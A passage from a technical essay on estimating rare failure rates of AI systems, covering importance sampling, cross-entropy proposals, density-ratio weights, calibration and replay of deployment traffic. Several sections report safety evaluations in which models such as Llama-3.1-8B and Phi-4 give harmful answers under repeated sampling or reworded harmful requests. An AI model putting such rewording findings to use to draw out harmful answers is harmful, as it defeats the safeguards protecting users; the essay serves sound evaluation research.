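This is the same weighted maximum-likelihood fit, applied to the failures alone. Here the evaluator uses the fitted distribution only to draw the next batch of tests and estimates the failure rate from a weighted count, whereas the procedure under examination takes the failure rate from the fitted distribution itself.

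Kim and colleagues use the method as follows.

1. Start with Q equal to P, which is uniform over all versions of a mathematics problem.
2. Draw a batch of problems from Q, run the AI system on them, and keep the failures.
3. Weight each failure by P/Q. For each variable in the template, such as a name or a number, calculate the weighted share of failures with each possible value.
4. Move Q a tenth of the way towards those shares. If there were no failures, leave Q unchanged.
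5. Repeat for ten rounds, then mix in a fraction λ of the original distribution P.
6. Estimate the failure rate with the plain weighted estimator.

The fifth step is Hesterberg's defensive mixture, which makes Q at least λP everywhere. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, and any failure possible under P is also possible in the tests. Kim and colleagues tried λ at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which limit the weights to 10, 3.3 and 2.

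One round of the method on the running example shows why the mixture is needed. The failures on tool-using tasks and on hazardous requests have the same total weight, so a full update would split the tests evenly between them and never test chat again. The standard error would be 0.45 in 100,000. With λ = 0.1, about 990 of 10,000 tests are chat, and the standard error rises only to 0.47. The tests can then still detect chat failures, but they include far fewer chat tests than the 4,000 in the original design. A single chat failure would now add 100 in 100,000 to the estimate, up from about 25.

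The even split is also worse than the 91–9 split, although the method was meant to approximate the ideal proposal. Kim and colleagues say that variance is lowest when the proposal is proportional to P times the failure probability, but this is exact only if each input either always fails or always succeeds. When failures on an input are partly random, the square-root rule applies instead. In the example, the mistake makes the estimate somewhat less precise but doesn't bias it.

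### The five-nines study

This method is well suited to the clustered failures that Kim and colleagues found. On a template about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's failures came on problems with one cup of water in the ratio, where the AI system tended to convert cups to teaspoons unnecessarily.

Their definition of failure also increased the concentration. The AI system answered each problem K times, and it failed if the majority vote was wrong. Voting removes occasional slips and leaves the problems that the system consistently gets wrong. The 156-fold saving was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with 16 votes. On the same template, the saving was 2.75-fold with 8 votes and 1.06-fold with 4. On another template, where the same system failed on 2.6% of problems, importance sampling saved nothing even with 16 votes.

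The study's most useful result compares two AI systems that both look nearly perfect. On one template with 16 votes, gpt-oss-20b (at low reasoning effort) had a failure rate of 0.0254%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had a rate of 0.0614%. The 99% margin of error was about 0.002 percentage points for each, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference on that template.

Kim and colleagues refer to five nines in their title, meaning a failure rate of 0.001%, but the lowest rate for which they report a saving is 0.017%. They left out 9 of the 27 combinations of AI system and template because they found no failures in about 100,000 problems. The cross-entropy method cannot start without a failure, so it did not work on these combinations, which were the most reliable. They give an upper bound of 0.00053% on their failure rates, but they calculated it by treating a million draws from stored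 answers as if they were fresh runs.

Kim and colleagues repeated each estimate 100 times and calculated savings only for settings in which 98% to 100% of the confidence intervals contained the reference value. They could identify these settings because they had calculated the reference value from a billion draws of stored answers. An evaluator who did not already know the failure rate could not tell which settings to discard.

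The study also does not estimate the failure rate on real traffic, because P is uniform over versions of a template. Real users do not send all versions equally often. For example, they would not ask about remoras on a dolphin with every permitted length equally often.

### Sampling the outputs of a language model

Several studies from 2026 fix the prompt and estimate how often an AI system would give a bad response to it. P is then the system's own distribution over responses, which the evaluator can calculate without data on users. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

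The proposal in most of these studies is an altered version of the AI system that misbehaves more often. The evaluator samples responses from the altered version, calculates each response's probability under both versions, and uses the ratio as its weight. The weights are exact, but they can vary widely for long responses. If the two versions' token probabilities differ by 1% at every token, always in the same direction, the ratio after 500 tokens is about 145.

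Sampling many responses to the same prompt reveals failures that a single test would miss. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the evaluators took only its most likely response. When they drew 10,000 responses to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Other work has estimated the rates of much rarer failures, but artificial ones. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, mostly estimated the probability that a particular token appears in a response. They could calculate accurate reference values for these events from next-token probabilities, even for probabilities of one in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, estimates from 128 draws from a trained proposal were typically within a factor of 16 of the true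 probability in 95% of repeated runs. This is crude, but plain sampling with 128 draws would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

Liu and colleagues sample only from the original AI system, not an altered one. They pause the responses at intervals, group them by how likely they seem to end in failure, and copy the likelier ones while dropping some of the rest. Each response carries a share of the total probability, and copying divides that share, so the total in every group stays the same. They prove that the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups. The same responses can also be used for a different definition of failure, whereas a proposal tuned to one definition may miss the failures under another.

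However, choosing the proposal does not always make the weights exact. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied how often a small story-writing model produces text that is very hard to read. Their proposals multiply P by an exponential function of the readability score, the form that I-projections take. Calculating each proposal's normalising constant would take too much computation, so they estimate the constants from the samples, and the error in these estimates carries over to the weights.

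The best empirical check comes from Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code and estimated how often it still wrote insecure code, with rates down to a few in 100,000. For 41 targets, each one version of the AI system on one task, they compared the estimates with direct counts from much larger plain samples. Of their main estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count.

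Those 37 estimates came from extrapolation, not reweighting. Reichherzer and colleagues measured the failure rate in an altered version where failures are common, worked out how quickly its logarithm changes with the strength of the alteration, and extrapolated back to the original. This assumes that the logarithm changes linearly all the way back. They also reweighted the same samples, which doesn't require that assumption. On short pieces of code, where each failure takes a single form, reweighting with a proposal chosen by a pilot study had a typical error of 19%, against 36% for extrapolation.

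On longer code, the results depended on whether the altered version wrote the same faulty programs as the original. Five of the 12 targets of this kind show the range:

| Rate from direct count | Share of the original's failures also seen in the altered version | Reweighted estimate ÷ count | Extrapolated estimate ÷ count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 100,000 | 0% | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| 10 in 100,000 | 0% | 11 | 0.86 |
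| 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| 390 in 100,000 | 90% | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| 19 in 100,000 | 97% | 1.08 | 1.88 |

Reweighting was the more accurate method when the overlap was high, but it could be wrong by a factor of nearly 80 when the overlap was low. In the first row, the 95% interval ran from 0.8% to 2% of the direct count, so an evaluator with only the reweighted estimate would have been confidently wrong. The 11 in the second row comes from one rare failure that turned up by chance and had a huge weight. Reichherzer and colleagues could calculate the overlap only because they had the direct counts.

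The table is consistent with the proof that the reweighted estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over an enormous number of repetitions would be right. The estimate was far too low in this batch because the altered version hardly ever writes the programs that account for most of the original's failures.

We can learn little about deployment from even a perfect estimate for one prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used another AI system to reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the AI system under test. The rewordings often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the probability was about one in a million for one request about spreading xenophobia and 19% for its worst rewording. Plain sampling confirmed that the worst rewordings produce harmful answers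 more often. I put less weight on the lowest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion, because 1,000 draws can easily miss the main ways of failing.

The failure rate in deployment is an average over all the wordings users choose, and a few bad wordings can account for most of it. Token probabilities give no information about how common each wording is.

The paper also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the probability that the worst of the other 70% would exceed a given rate, and the predictions were good. Both groups came from the same rewording procedure, so this does not show that such predictions would hold for requests from real users.

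### How many tests are enough

Unbiasedness is a property of the average over many repetitions, and an evaluator usually gets only one. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that in a fairly general setting, accurate estimation of an average under P takes about exp(D(P‖Q)) draws from Q. For a failure rate, P(·|F) takes the place of P, and the requirement becomes

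n ≈ exp( D(P(·|F)‖Q) )

The cross-entropy method minimises this divergence, since P(·|F) is Q*. A better fit therefore reduces the number of tests required. If the evaluator samples from deployment itself, the divergence is −log μ and the number of tests required is 1/μ, or 50,000 in the running example.

For the skewed tests, Q gives a probability of 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004 to a failed tool-using task and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to a failed hazardous request. Each makes up half of P(·|F), so the divergence is

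½ log(0.5/0.0004) + ½ log(0.5/0.02) = 5.17 nats

and exp(5.17) is about 177. The evaluator ran 10,000 tests, which looks very comfortable.

However, 177 is only a rough guide. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the full result of Chatterjee and Diaconis for rare events. Write D for the divergence above. If n = exp(D + t), the average relative error is at most

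exp(−t/4) + 2 √Prob( log( P(x|F)/Q(x) ) > D + t/2 )

where x is a draw from P(·|F). The second term is small only if few failures have a log-ratio well above the average. In the example, the log-ratio is 7.13 for failed tool-using tasks and 3.22 for failed hazardous requests. With 10,000 tests, t is 4.03 and the threshold D + t/2 is 7.19. Neither kind of failure exceeds it, and the bound on the average relative error is 36%. With 1,000 tests the threshold is 6.04, half of all failures exceed it, and the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

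A run of 1,000 tests would usually give an estimate of about half the true failure rate, with a standard error too small to reveal the problem. The run would include 400 tool-using tasks, with a 67% chance that none fail. The evaluator would then typically see 20 failures, all on hazardous requests, and estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 0.22 in 100,000. The true rate is 2 in 100,000, more than four standard errors higher. In the other third of runs, at least one tool-using task fails and the estimate is 3.5 in 100,000 or more. These overestimates keep the average across runs correct.

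Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, explain this behaviour in general. They consider events that depend on the average of k independent variables and become exponentially rarer as k grows, and let the number of draws grow as exp(rk). Using Sanov's theorem, they show that if r is too small, the weighted average settles on the probability of a smaller event, the part of F that a sample of that size can reach. As r increases, this part grows and the estimate rises towards the true probability, reaching it when the sample size is about exp(kD), where D is again a KL divergence from the conditional distribution to the proposal, now for a single variable.

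The evaluator cannot detect this problem from the sample variance, because it is calculated from the same reachable part. Choi and Glynn point out that the common rule of sampling until the estimated relative variance is small can therefore stop much too early. The evaluator cannot check the required sample size directly either, because calculating D(P(·|F)‖Q) requires knowing where the failures are.

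A defensive mixture guarantees that the tests can eventually reach every failure, but with a fixed budget it may contribute only a few draws to the region that matters, which is the main weakness in the case for exact weights.

### Effective sample size

Many evaluators check weighted data by calculating the effective sample size, (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i². It equals n when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. In the running example the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 24,500, so the effective sample size is

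10,000² / 24,500 ≈ 4,082

The effective sample size of 4,082 has almost nothing to do with the failure rate. Its formula does not contain the failure indicator, so the result would be 4,082 whether the AI system failed every test or none. The 4,000 chat tests, which have equal weights and no failures, account for nearly all of it. The number would be useful when estimating something that every input contributes to, such as average response length. Sampling 10,000 inputs from deployment would give a perfect effective sample size of 10,000, but the evaluator would probably see no failures.

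*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes a version based on KL divergence, which divides n by the exponential of the divergence between the normalised weights and equal weights. It gives about 4,234 here and has the same defect.

A better check uses only the failures. Their weights add up to 0.2 and the squares to 0.00255, which gives an effective sample size of 0.2²/0.00255, or 15.7 out of 204. Yang and colleagues show how this relates to the error of the estimate. If r is the failure rate in the tests, the variance of μ̂ is

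(μ²/n) × [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ]

where χ² is the chi-square divergence between P(·|F) and Q(·|F), without the factor of ½ used earlier. The first term reflects how rarely the tests fail, and the second how unevenly the proposal covers the different failures. With r = 2.04%, the terms are 48 and 588. Over 90% of the variance therefore comes from the mismatch between the 200 hazardous failures, which the tests heavily overproduce, and the four tool-use failures, which matter just as much.

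But the check on failures can also mislead. In the run of 1,000 tests with no tool-use failures, all 20 failures have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 20, the highest possible. It is this high because the run missed the tool-use failures, which make up half of the true failure rate. Yang and colleagues use this measure to adjust their proposals during training, and warn that it can stay high no matter how badly the proposal covers failures that have not yet appeared. A high value is therefore only weak evidence that there is no problem, though a low value is good evidence of one.

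### Exact weights for an assumed world

In simulations of physical systems, the evaluator can also calculate the weights exactly, but P is itself an assumption. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the certification company DNV, gives the example of a car following another that brakes suddenly. Most combinations of distance and speed are harmless, so the evaluator first uses a statistical model to find the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations. The evaluator then tests heavily near that boundary, mixes in some ordinary driving as a defence, and reweights the results. This gives an upper bound on the probability of failure at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%.

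The evaluator set the probability of each combination in the tests, but has to estimate its probability in ordinary driving, typically by fitting a distribution to recorded traffic. If following too closely at high speed is twice as common on real roads as in the fitted distribution, the estimate misses half of the collisions caused by following too closely at high speed. More simulated runs would tighten the bound without correcting this error. DNV states that its guarantee depends on the assumed operating distribution and on how well the simulator matches the real system.

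Likewise, the evaluator can learn the 0.01% share of hazardous requests in the running example only from data on real use.

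## Estimating the weights from deployment data

Developers who already run a product usually have records of real use, such as the messages users sent to an earlier AI system. Many statisticians would estimate the weights from a sample of these inputs and then reweight the tests as before. They do not need to know whether the AI system failed on any deployment input, because the weights depend only on the inputs. (Papers on this subject often call deployment inputs "test" or "target" data, and the evaluator's tests "training" or "source" data.)

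One way to estimate the weights is to estimate P and Q separately and divide. With three kinds of input, this only takes counting. It works much less well when inputs have many features, because most combinations of features never appear in the sample. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, by Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, reports simulations in which the error of this method rose sharply as the number of input dimensions grew from 1 to 20. They and others prefer to estimate the ratio P/Q directly.

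### Classifiers and direct fitting

One direct method is to train a classifier to tell deployment inputs from test inputs. Let c(x) be the probability it gives that input x came from deployment. If the evaluator has m deployment inputs and n test inputs, and the classifier's probabilities are accurate, Bayes' rule gives c(x)/(1 − c(x)) = mP(x)/(nQ(x)). The estimated weight is therefore

ŵ(x) = (n/m) · c(x)/(1 − c(x))

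*Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Large-scale Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Tsuboi, Kashima and colleagues, 2009) describes this method with logistic regression as the classifier. In the running example, suppose the evaluator collects 10,000 deployment inputs containing exactly the expected number of each kind, including one hazardous request. The tests contain 2,000 hazardous requests, so the odds that a hazardous request came from deployment are 1 to 2,000. Its estimated weight is 0.0005, which is correct but depends on a single logged request.

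The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, and a classifier that separates tests from deployment data too well is useless. If all the tests came from a recognisable template, the classifier could identify every one, and every test would get a weight of almost zero.

Sugiyama and colleagues fit the weights by minimum KL divergence instead. Multiplying Q by ŵ gives an estimate of P, and their Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) looks for the ŵ that minimises

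D(P‖ŵQ) = Σ P(x) log( P(x)/Q(x) ) − Σ P(x) log ŵ(x)

The first term does not depend on ŵ, so the evaluator maximises the average of log ŵ over the deployment sample, while keeping ŵ non-negative and its average over the tests equal to 1. This is ordinary maximum likelihood, with the deployment inputs as the data and ŵQ as the fitted model. In the original version, ŵ is a sum of up to 100 bell-shaped curves centred on deployment inputs. The evaluator chooses their width by cross-validation, selecting the width that makes held-out deployment inputs most probable under the fitted model.

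Sugiyama and colleagues used estimated weights to train predictors on nine benchmark datasets, and compared their errors with those of predictors trained without weights. The ratio of weighted to unweighted error averaged 0.94 for KLIEP, 1.06 for logistic regression and 1.07 for separate estimates of P and Q. KLIEP's 6% improvement was small compared with the variation between repeated runs. In a similar simulation, Tsuboi and colleagues found logistic regression slightly more accurate than the original KLIEP, so neither method is clearly better.

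Tsuboi and colleagues also proposed a log-linear version of KLIEP,

ŵ(x) = exp(λ·s(x)) / Z

where s(x) is a list of features of the input, λ has one coefficient per feature, and Z makes the weights average 1 over the tests. At the best λ, the gradient of the objective is zero, which gives

(1/n) Σ_tests ŵ(x_i) s(x_i) = (1/m) Σ_deployment s(x_j)

The weighted tests therefore have the same average features as the deployment sample. The evaluator needs only those averages from deployment, so a company could release a few numbers about its traffic and keep its users' conversations private.

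### Calibration as an I-projection

Survey statisticians have long reweighted samples using only population averages. A pollster who interviewed too few young people, but knows the age distribution from a census, can reweight the answers until the ages match. Many sets of weights would do this. Entropy balancing, which the political scientist Jens Hainmueller proposed, picks the set closest to equal weights in KL divergence.

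Write v_i for the share of the total weight on test i, and s̄ for the feature averages in deployment. Entropy balancing minimises Σ v_i log(n v_i), the divergence of the reweighted tests from the unweighted ones, subject to Σ v_i = 1 and Σ v_i s(x_i) = s̄. With a Lagrange multiplier κ for the first constraint and multipliers λ for the others, setting the derivative with respect to v_i to zero gives

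log(n v_i) + 1 − κ − λ·s(x_i) = 0

The weight w_i = n v_i is therefore proportional to exp(λ·s(x_i)). The reweighted distribution is the I-projection of the test distribution onto the set of distributions whose averages of s match those in deployment, and it has the exponential form that Csiszár found for linear constraints.

*Entropy Balancing is Doubly Robust* (Zhao and Percival, 2015) finds λ by minimising log Σ exp(λ·s(x_i)) − λ·s̄. Apart from a constant, this is the log-linear KLIEP objective with its sign reversed, so the two methods give identical weights. Logistic regression on the same features also gives log-linear weights, but it maximises a different function and generally gives a different λ. In the running example, all three methods give the same weights if the features identify every kind of input.

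Raking, an older survey method, reaches the I-projection by matching one average at a time. The evaluator in the running example could first scale the weights until tool-using tasks make up 1% of the total, which leaves hazardous requests at 33%. Scaling hazardous requests down to 0.01% raises tool-using tasks to 1.49%. Scaling those back to 1% moves hazardous requests only to 0.01005%, so the evaluator has nearly finished after three steps. Each step is an I-projection, and Csiszár proved that repeating the steps converges to the I-projection that matches all the averages.

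*A Framework for Covariate Balance using Bregman Distances* (Josey, Juarez-Colunga and colleagues, 2019) shows that other calibration methods have the same geometry with a different measure of distance. Unlike squared distance, KL divergence keeps every weight positive. All these methods need the tests to overlap sufficiently with deployment. For instance, if the average deployment input were longer than the longest test, no positive weights could match the average length. Josey and colleagues warn that with too little overlap, the weights either do not exist or are unstable and give biased results.

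The log-linear form is an assumption about how P differs from Q, and it will rarely be exactly true. The weights can still be useful when it is false, because they still make the tests match deployment on the chosen features, as *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (2021) explains. Evaluators can also allow a small mismatch in each feature, which makes the weights less erratic when there are many features to match.

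### When estimated weights are more precise

Estimated weights can give a more precise result than the true weights. Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003) proved this in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score*, for the effect of a treatment that some people receive and others do not. The propensity score is the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment, and researchers weight each person's outcome by the inverse of that probability. Weighting by a flexible estimate of the score is efficient, meaning that it has the lowest large-sample variance possible without extra assumptions. Weighting by the true score generally has a higher variance.

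The explanation is that estimated weights correct for chance imbalances in the sample. In an expanded proof, Hirano and colleagues write down what each person contributes to the error. Let T be 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for the others, Y the outcome, p(X) the true propensity score and β the average outcome under treatment. With the true score, a person contributes TY/p(X) − β. Estimating the score subtracts

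E(Y|X) · (T − p(X)) / p(X)

which is the part of the error that comes from treating more or fewer people of that type than expected.

The same thing can happen with tests. Suppose the evaluator draws 10,000 inputs at random from Q and happens to get 4,100 tool-using tasks instead of the expected 4,000. With the exact weight of 0.025, these tasks count for 1.025% of deployment, when they should count for 1%. Dividing 1% by their actual share of the tests, 41%, gives a weight of 0.0244, which removes the excess.

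Using the actual shares of the tests, however, gains almost nothing when failures are rare. In the running example, it would reduce the variance of the estimated failure rate by about 0.14%. Nearly all the variance comes from how many tasks of a given kind happen to fail, which better weights do not change. The gain would be large only if the kind of input almost determined whether the AI system failed.

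The theorem also does not mean that estimating P from logs is better than knowing it. Hirano and colleagues use one random sample of people to estimate each person's probability of receiving the treatment, called the propensity score. An evaluator draws the tests and the deployment inputs separately, and chance variation in the deployment sample adds error that an evaluator who knew P would not have. *Estimation of Causal Effects Using Propensity Score Weighting* also states that the estimate of the propensity score must be flexible enough to follow the score's true shape.

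### Adding a prediction of failure

The evaluator can guard against bad weights by also predicting which inputs will fail. Let g(x) be the predicted probability of failure on input x. A doubly robust estimator averages the predictions over the deployment sample, then uses the weighted tests to correct them:

μ̂_DR = (1/m) Σ_deployment g(x_j) + (1/n) Σ_tests ŵ(x_i) ( 1_F(x_i) − g(x_i) )

If p(x) is the true probability of failure on x, and the evaluator fitted ŵ and g on separate data, the average error is

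E_Q[ (ŵ(x) − w(x)) · (p(x) − g(x)) ]

This error is zero if either the weights or the predictions are right, so the estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true failure rate as the amount of data grows. When both are slightly wrong, the error is a product of two small numbers, which is the method's main advantage.

Zhao and Percival proved that entropy balancing is doubly robust, even though the evaluator never fits a prediction of failure. The calibrated failure rate is consistent if either log w(x) or p(x) is a linear function of the matched features s(x). The weighted tests and the deployment sample have the same averages of s(x), and so of any linear function of s(x), which means that adding a prediction linear in s(x) would leave the estimate unchanged. Zhao and Percival also assume sufficient overlap, and that the features capture everything that affects both the outcome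 and which group a person is in.

Even a single feature can be enough to get the failure rate right. Suppose the evaluator somehow knows the failure probability of each kind of input (0 for chat, 0.1% for tool-using tasks and 10% for hazardous requests) and matches only the average of this probability in deployment, 2 in 100,000. The I-projection is then a mix of 98% chat, 2% tool-using tasks and practically no hazardous requests. This mix differs from the one in deployment but has the same failure rate.

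In practice the evaluator would have to use predicted probabilities, and when failures are rare, even small errors in them matter. If the prediction for ordinary chat were too high by 10 in 100,000, the average prediction in deployment would be too high by about the same amount, which is five times the true failure rate. Only accurate weights could then correct this error. Zhao and Percival repeat a warning from Kang and Schafer that doubly robust estimators can amplify the bias from a wrong propensity score.

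### Mandoline

*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) applied these ideas to evaluating machine-learning systems. It used image and text classifiers much smaller than current AI systems, but the evaluator's problem was the same, with labelled tests from one distribution and unlabelled inputs from another. Its main idea is that people often know roughly how the two distributions differ. The user describes the differences with "slices", which are simple yes-or-no functions of an input, such as whether a comment contains the word "man". Mandoline then fits log-linear KLIEP weights to the slices using half the labelled data, and estimates accuracy from the other half. If a slice is unreliable, the user can supply a table of how often it is wrong.

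Ignoring irrelevant features was a large part of the benefit. In one simulation, Chen and colleagues added a feature that appeared in every deployment input and very few tests but did not affect accuracy. A classifier that used all the features put most of the weight on those few tests. Its estimate was worse than the uncorrected estimate, while Mandoline's relative error was 0.01.

The results on real data, in percentage points of accuracy, were as follows.

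| Task | Difference between tests and deployment | Error without weights | Error with classifier weights | Error with Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting photographs of faces by sex (ResNet-50) | Blurry images rise from 1% to 30% | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Detecting toxic comments | Different mix of identity groups | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | More varied kinds of text | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

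For the photographs and comments, the slices came from dataset labels that described the change completely. Replacing the comment labels with keyword searches did not make the estimate worse, and the error was 0.10 points. For the sentence pairs, nobody knew exactly what had changed, so Chen and colleagues used slices based on the system's predictions and how uncertain it was. Mandoline's largest error across eight systems was 5.9 points, compared with 17.9 for classifier weights. On a simpler version of the task, with two answers instead of three, all the other weighting methods did worse than using no weights.

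(Chen and colleagues write that their classifier baseline gives the same weights as log-linear KLIEP, and cite Tsuboi and colleagues for this. Tsuboi and colleagues show only that the weights have the same form.)

This is good evidence that estimated weights can improve estimates of ordinary accuracy. It is much weaker evidence about rare failures, because even the smallest error in the table, 0.03 percentage points, is 30 in 100,000, or 15 times the failure rate in the running example.

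### Later evaluation methods

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) uses classifier weights without requiring the user to describe the change. The method is for systems that give a confidence with each yes-or-no prediction. It uses the weights to fit a correction that turns confidences into accurate probabilities for deployment, then averages the results over the deployment inputs.

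They tested it on 959 combinations of a US census dataset and a prediction system, using data from 2016 to estimate performance in 2017 and 2018. Their method beat every other method they tried on three measures of performance. They left out Mandoline because it needs the user's input, so we can't tell from this experiment whether automatic weights are better than well-chosen slices.

Białek and colleagues also prove that, for measures such as accuracy, the error in the estimate is no larger than the average error in the corrected probabilities. The failure rate in the running example is 2 in 100,000, so the guarantee would help there only if the average error in the probabilities were smaller than that. They estimated performance for blocks of 2,000 records, and at that failure rate only about one block in 25 would contain a failure.

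Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, train a neural network to estimate the ratio. They require its weights to average 1 over the tests and, optionally, to match chosen deployment averages. They then calculate upper limits on a predictor's error in deployment. In their experiments on real data, one of these limits held less often than it should have. The failures increased with the size of the label shift, a change in how common the outcomes are, which their method assumes does not occur. Enabe and Provasi interpret this as confirming that the covariate-shift assumption matters, not as a defect in the limit. An evaluator without outcomes from deployment would not have known that the limit had failed.

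### Weights without an upper limit

Most earlier theory assumed that no weight could exceed some fixed number. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, give a simple example where this assumption fails. If the length x of an input has density exp(−x) in the tests and x exp(−x) in deployment, the weight is x, which has no upper limit. Xu and colleagues prove that least squares and logistic regression can still estimate the weights at nearly the best possible rate, provided that very large weights are rare enough in the tests.

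They also find that training a predictor may not require weights. In their simulations, unweighted training could do better than training weighted by the exact ratio. This fits Shimodaira's result that weights are unnecessary when the model family contains the true relationship, but estimating a failure rate by counting failures still requires them.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, first estimate a ratio that does have a limit,

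φ(x) = P(x) / ( (1 − α) Q(x) + α P(x) )

which can never exceed 1/α. This resembles Hesterberg's defensive mixture, except that the mixture exists only in the calculation and the evaluator does not sample from it. They then cap the estimate and convert it back into an estimate of P/Q. For this to work, the weights must have a finite average of some power higher than the square, and φ must be a sufficiently smooth function.

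Their guarantees require a great deal of deployment data. In the least smooth case they allow, if all powers of the weights have finite averages, the error in the ratio shrinks at best with roughly the fourth root of the number of unlabelled inputs, so halving the error takes at least about 16 times as many inputs. To guarantee that a predictor trained with estimated weights learns nearly as fast as possible, the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution has to grow as the square of the number of labelled ones. Ignoring constants, 10,000 labelled tests would require about 100 million unlabelled inputs from each distribution. A smoother ratio reduces this number, to about a million in one intermediate case. A large AI company may well have that many logged inputs, but an outside evaluator probably would not.

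In the running example no weight exceeds 2.475, so these problems do not arise. The evaluator can still get the failure rate badly wrong by matching the wrong features.

### Matching only one share

Suppose the AI company tells the evaluator only that tool-using tasks make up 1% of deployment, and the evaluator calibrates the test weights to that figure. Tool-using tasks get their correct weight of 0.025. All other inputs, both chat and hazardous requests, get 0.99/0.6 = 1.65, because the calculation only uses whether an input is a tool-using task.

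| Kind of input | Deployment (P) | Tests (Q) | Tests after matching the tool-using share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 98.99% | 40% | 66% |
| Tool-using tasks | 1% | 40% | 1% |
| Hazardous requests | 0.01% | 20% | 33% |

The estimated failure rate is

(4 × 0.025 + 200 × 1.65) / 10,000 = 3.3%

or about 1,650 times the 2 in 100,000 that the evaluator would get by matching all three shares. It is also further from the truth than the raw rate of 2.04%. A classifier or KLIEP would make the same mistake if its only feature were whether an input is a tool-using task.

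By the Pythagorean equality, the calibration's projection removed 0.46 of the 0.86 nats between deployment and the tests, leaving 0.40. The reweighted tests are therefore closer to deployment in KL divergence than the original tests were, but their failure rate is further from deployment's. This is possible because KL divergence measures the whole mix of inputs, and the failures here depend on a kind of input that makes up 0.01% of it.

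The usual checks would not reveal the mistake. The share of tool-using tasks matches exactly, and the effective sample size is about 6,120, which looks better than the 4,082 for the correct weights. The standard error, calculated as before, is 0.23 percentage points, so the true failure rate is about 14 standard errors below the estimate.

Double robustness does not help either. Chat and hazardous requests have very different weights and very different failure rates, so neither log w(x) nor p(x) is a linear function of the one matched feature. Separate predictions of failure could fix this, but they would have to be very accurate. If the evaluator predicted a 9% failure rate for hazardous requests instead of the true 10%, and was right about everything else, the doubly robust estimate would still be 0.33%, or about 166 times too high.

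Matching a different share would reduce the error but not remove it. Matching only the share of hazardous requests gives an estimate of 51 in 100,000, because tool-using tasks are still far too common in the reweighted tests. Matching only the share of chat gives 34 in 100,000.

Chen and colleagues ran into a similar problem with real data when they estimated accuracy on HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. Among such pairs in their original tests, the second sentence failed to follow from the first only 1.7% of the time, compared with 50% in HANS. A slice for shared words could not correct this difference, and the average error was 16.9 percentage points. Adding slices for signs of contradiction, sentence structure and the system's uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points. Adding the output of a classifier trained to recognise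 HANS reduced it to 0.6 points. To make the estimate possible, they had moved 1% of HANS into the tests.

An evaluator with logged inputs could discover the mistake in the running example by comparing the reweighted tests with the logs on a feature that the calibration did not use. The weights imply 3,300 hazardous requests per 10,000 inputs, while the logs would contain about one. But the evaluator would have to think to look for hazardous requests and be able to recognise them, because projection corrects only the differences that its features describe.

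## Replaying real traffic instead of reweighting tests

An evaluator who has logs of real use can skip the reweighting and run the new AI system on the logged inputs. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take this approach and call it deployment simulation. A random sample of deployment inputs contains every kind of input in about the right proportion, including kinds nobody thought to look for, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose features to match.

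A more basic argument for replay is that weights correct the mix of inputs but not a difference in the system's behaviour between tests and real use. Suppose the AI system in the running example fails on 0.1% of tool-using tasks in tests but 0.4% in real use. Its true failure rate is then 5 in 100,000. The weighted tests still give 2 in 100,000, with a standard error of 0.5 in 100,000, and running more of them would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate.

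Replay needs many more runs than reweighting. At a failure rate of 2 in 100,000, replaying 200,000 conversations would produce about four failures, and the estimated rate would have a standard error of 1 in 100,000.

### The replay procedure

Williams and colleagues forecast the behaviour of a new AI system as follows.

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous AI system. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
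2. Have the new AI system write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new AI system and compare.

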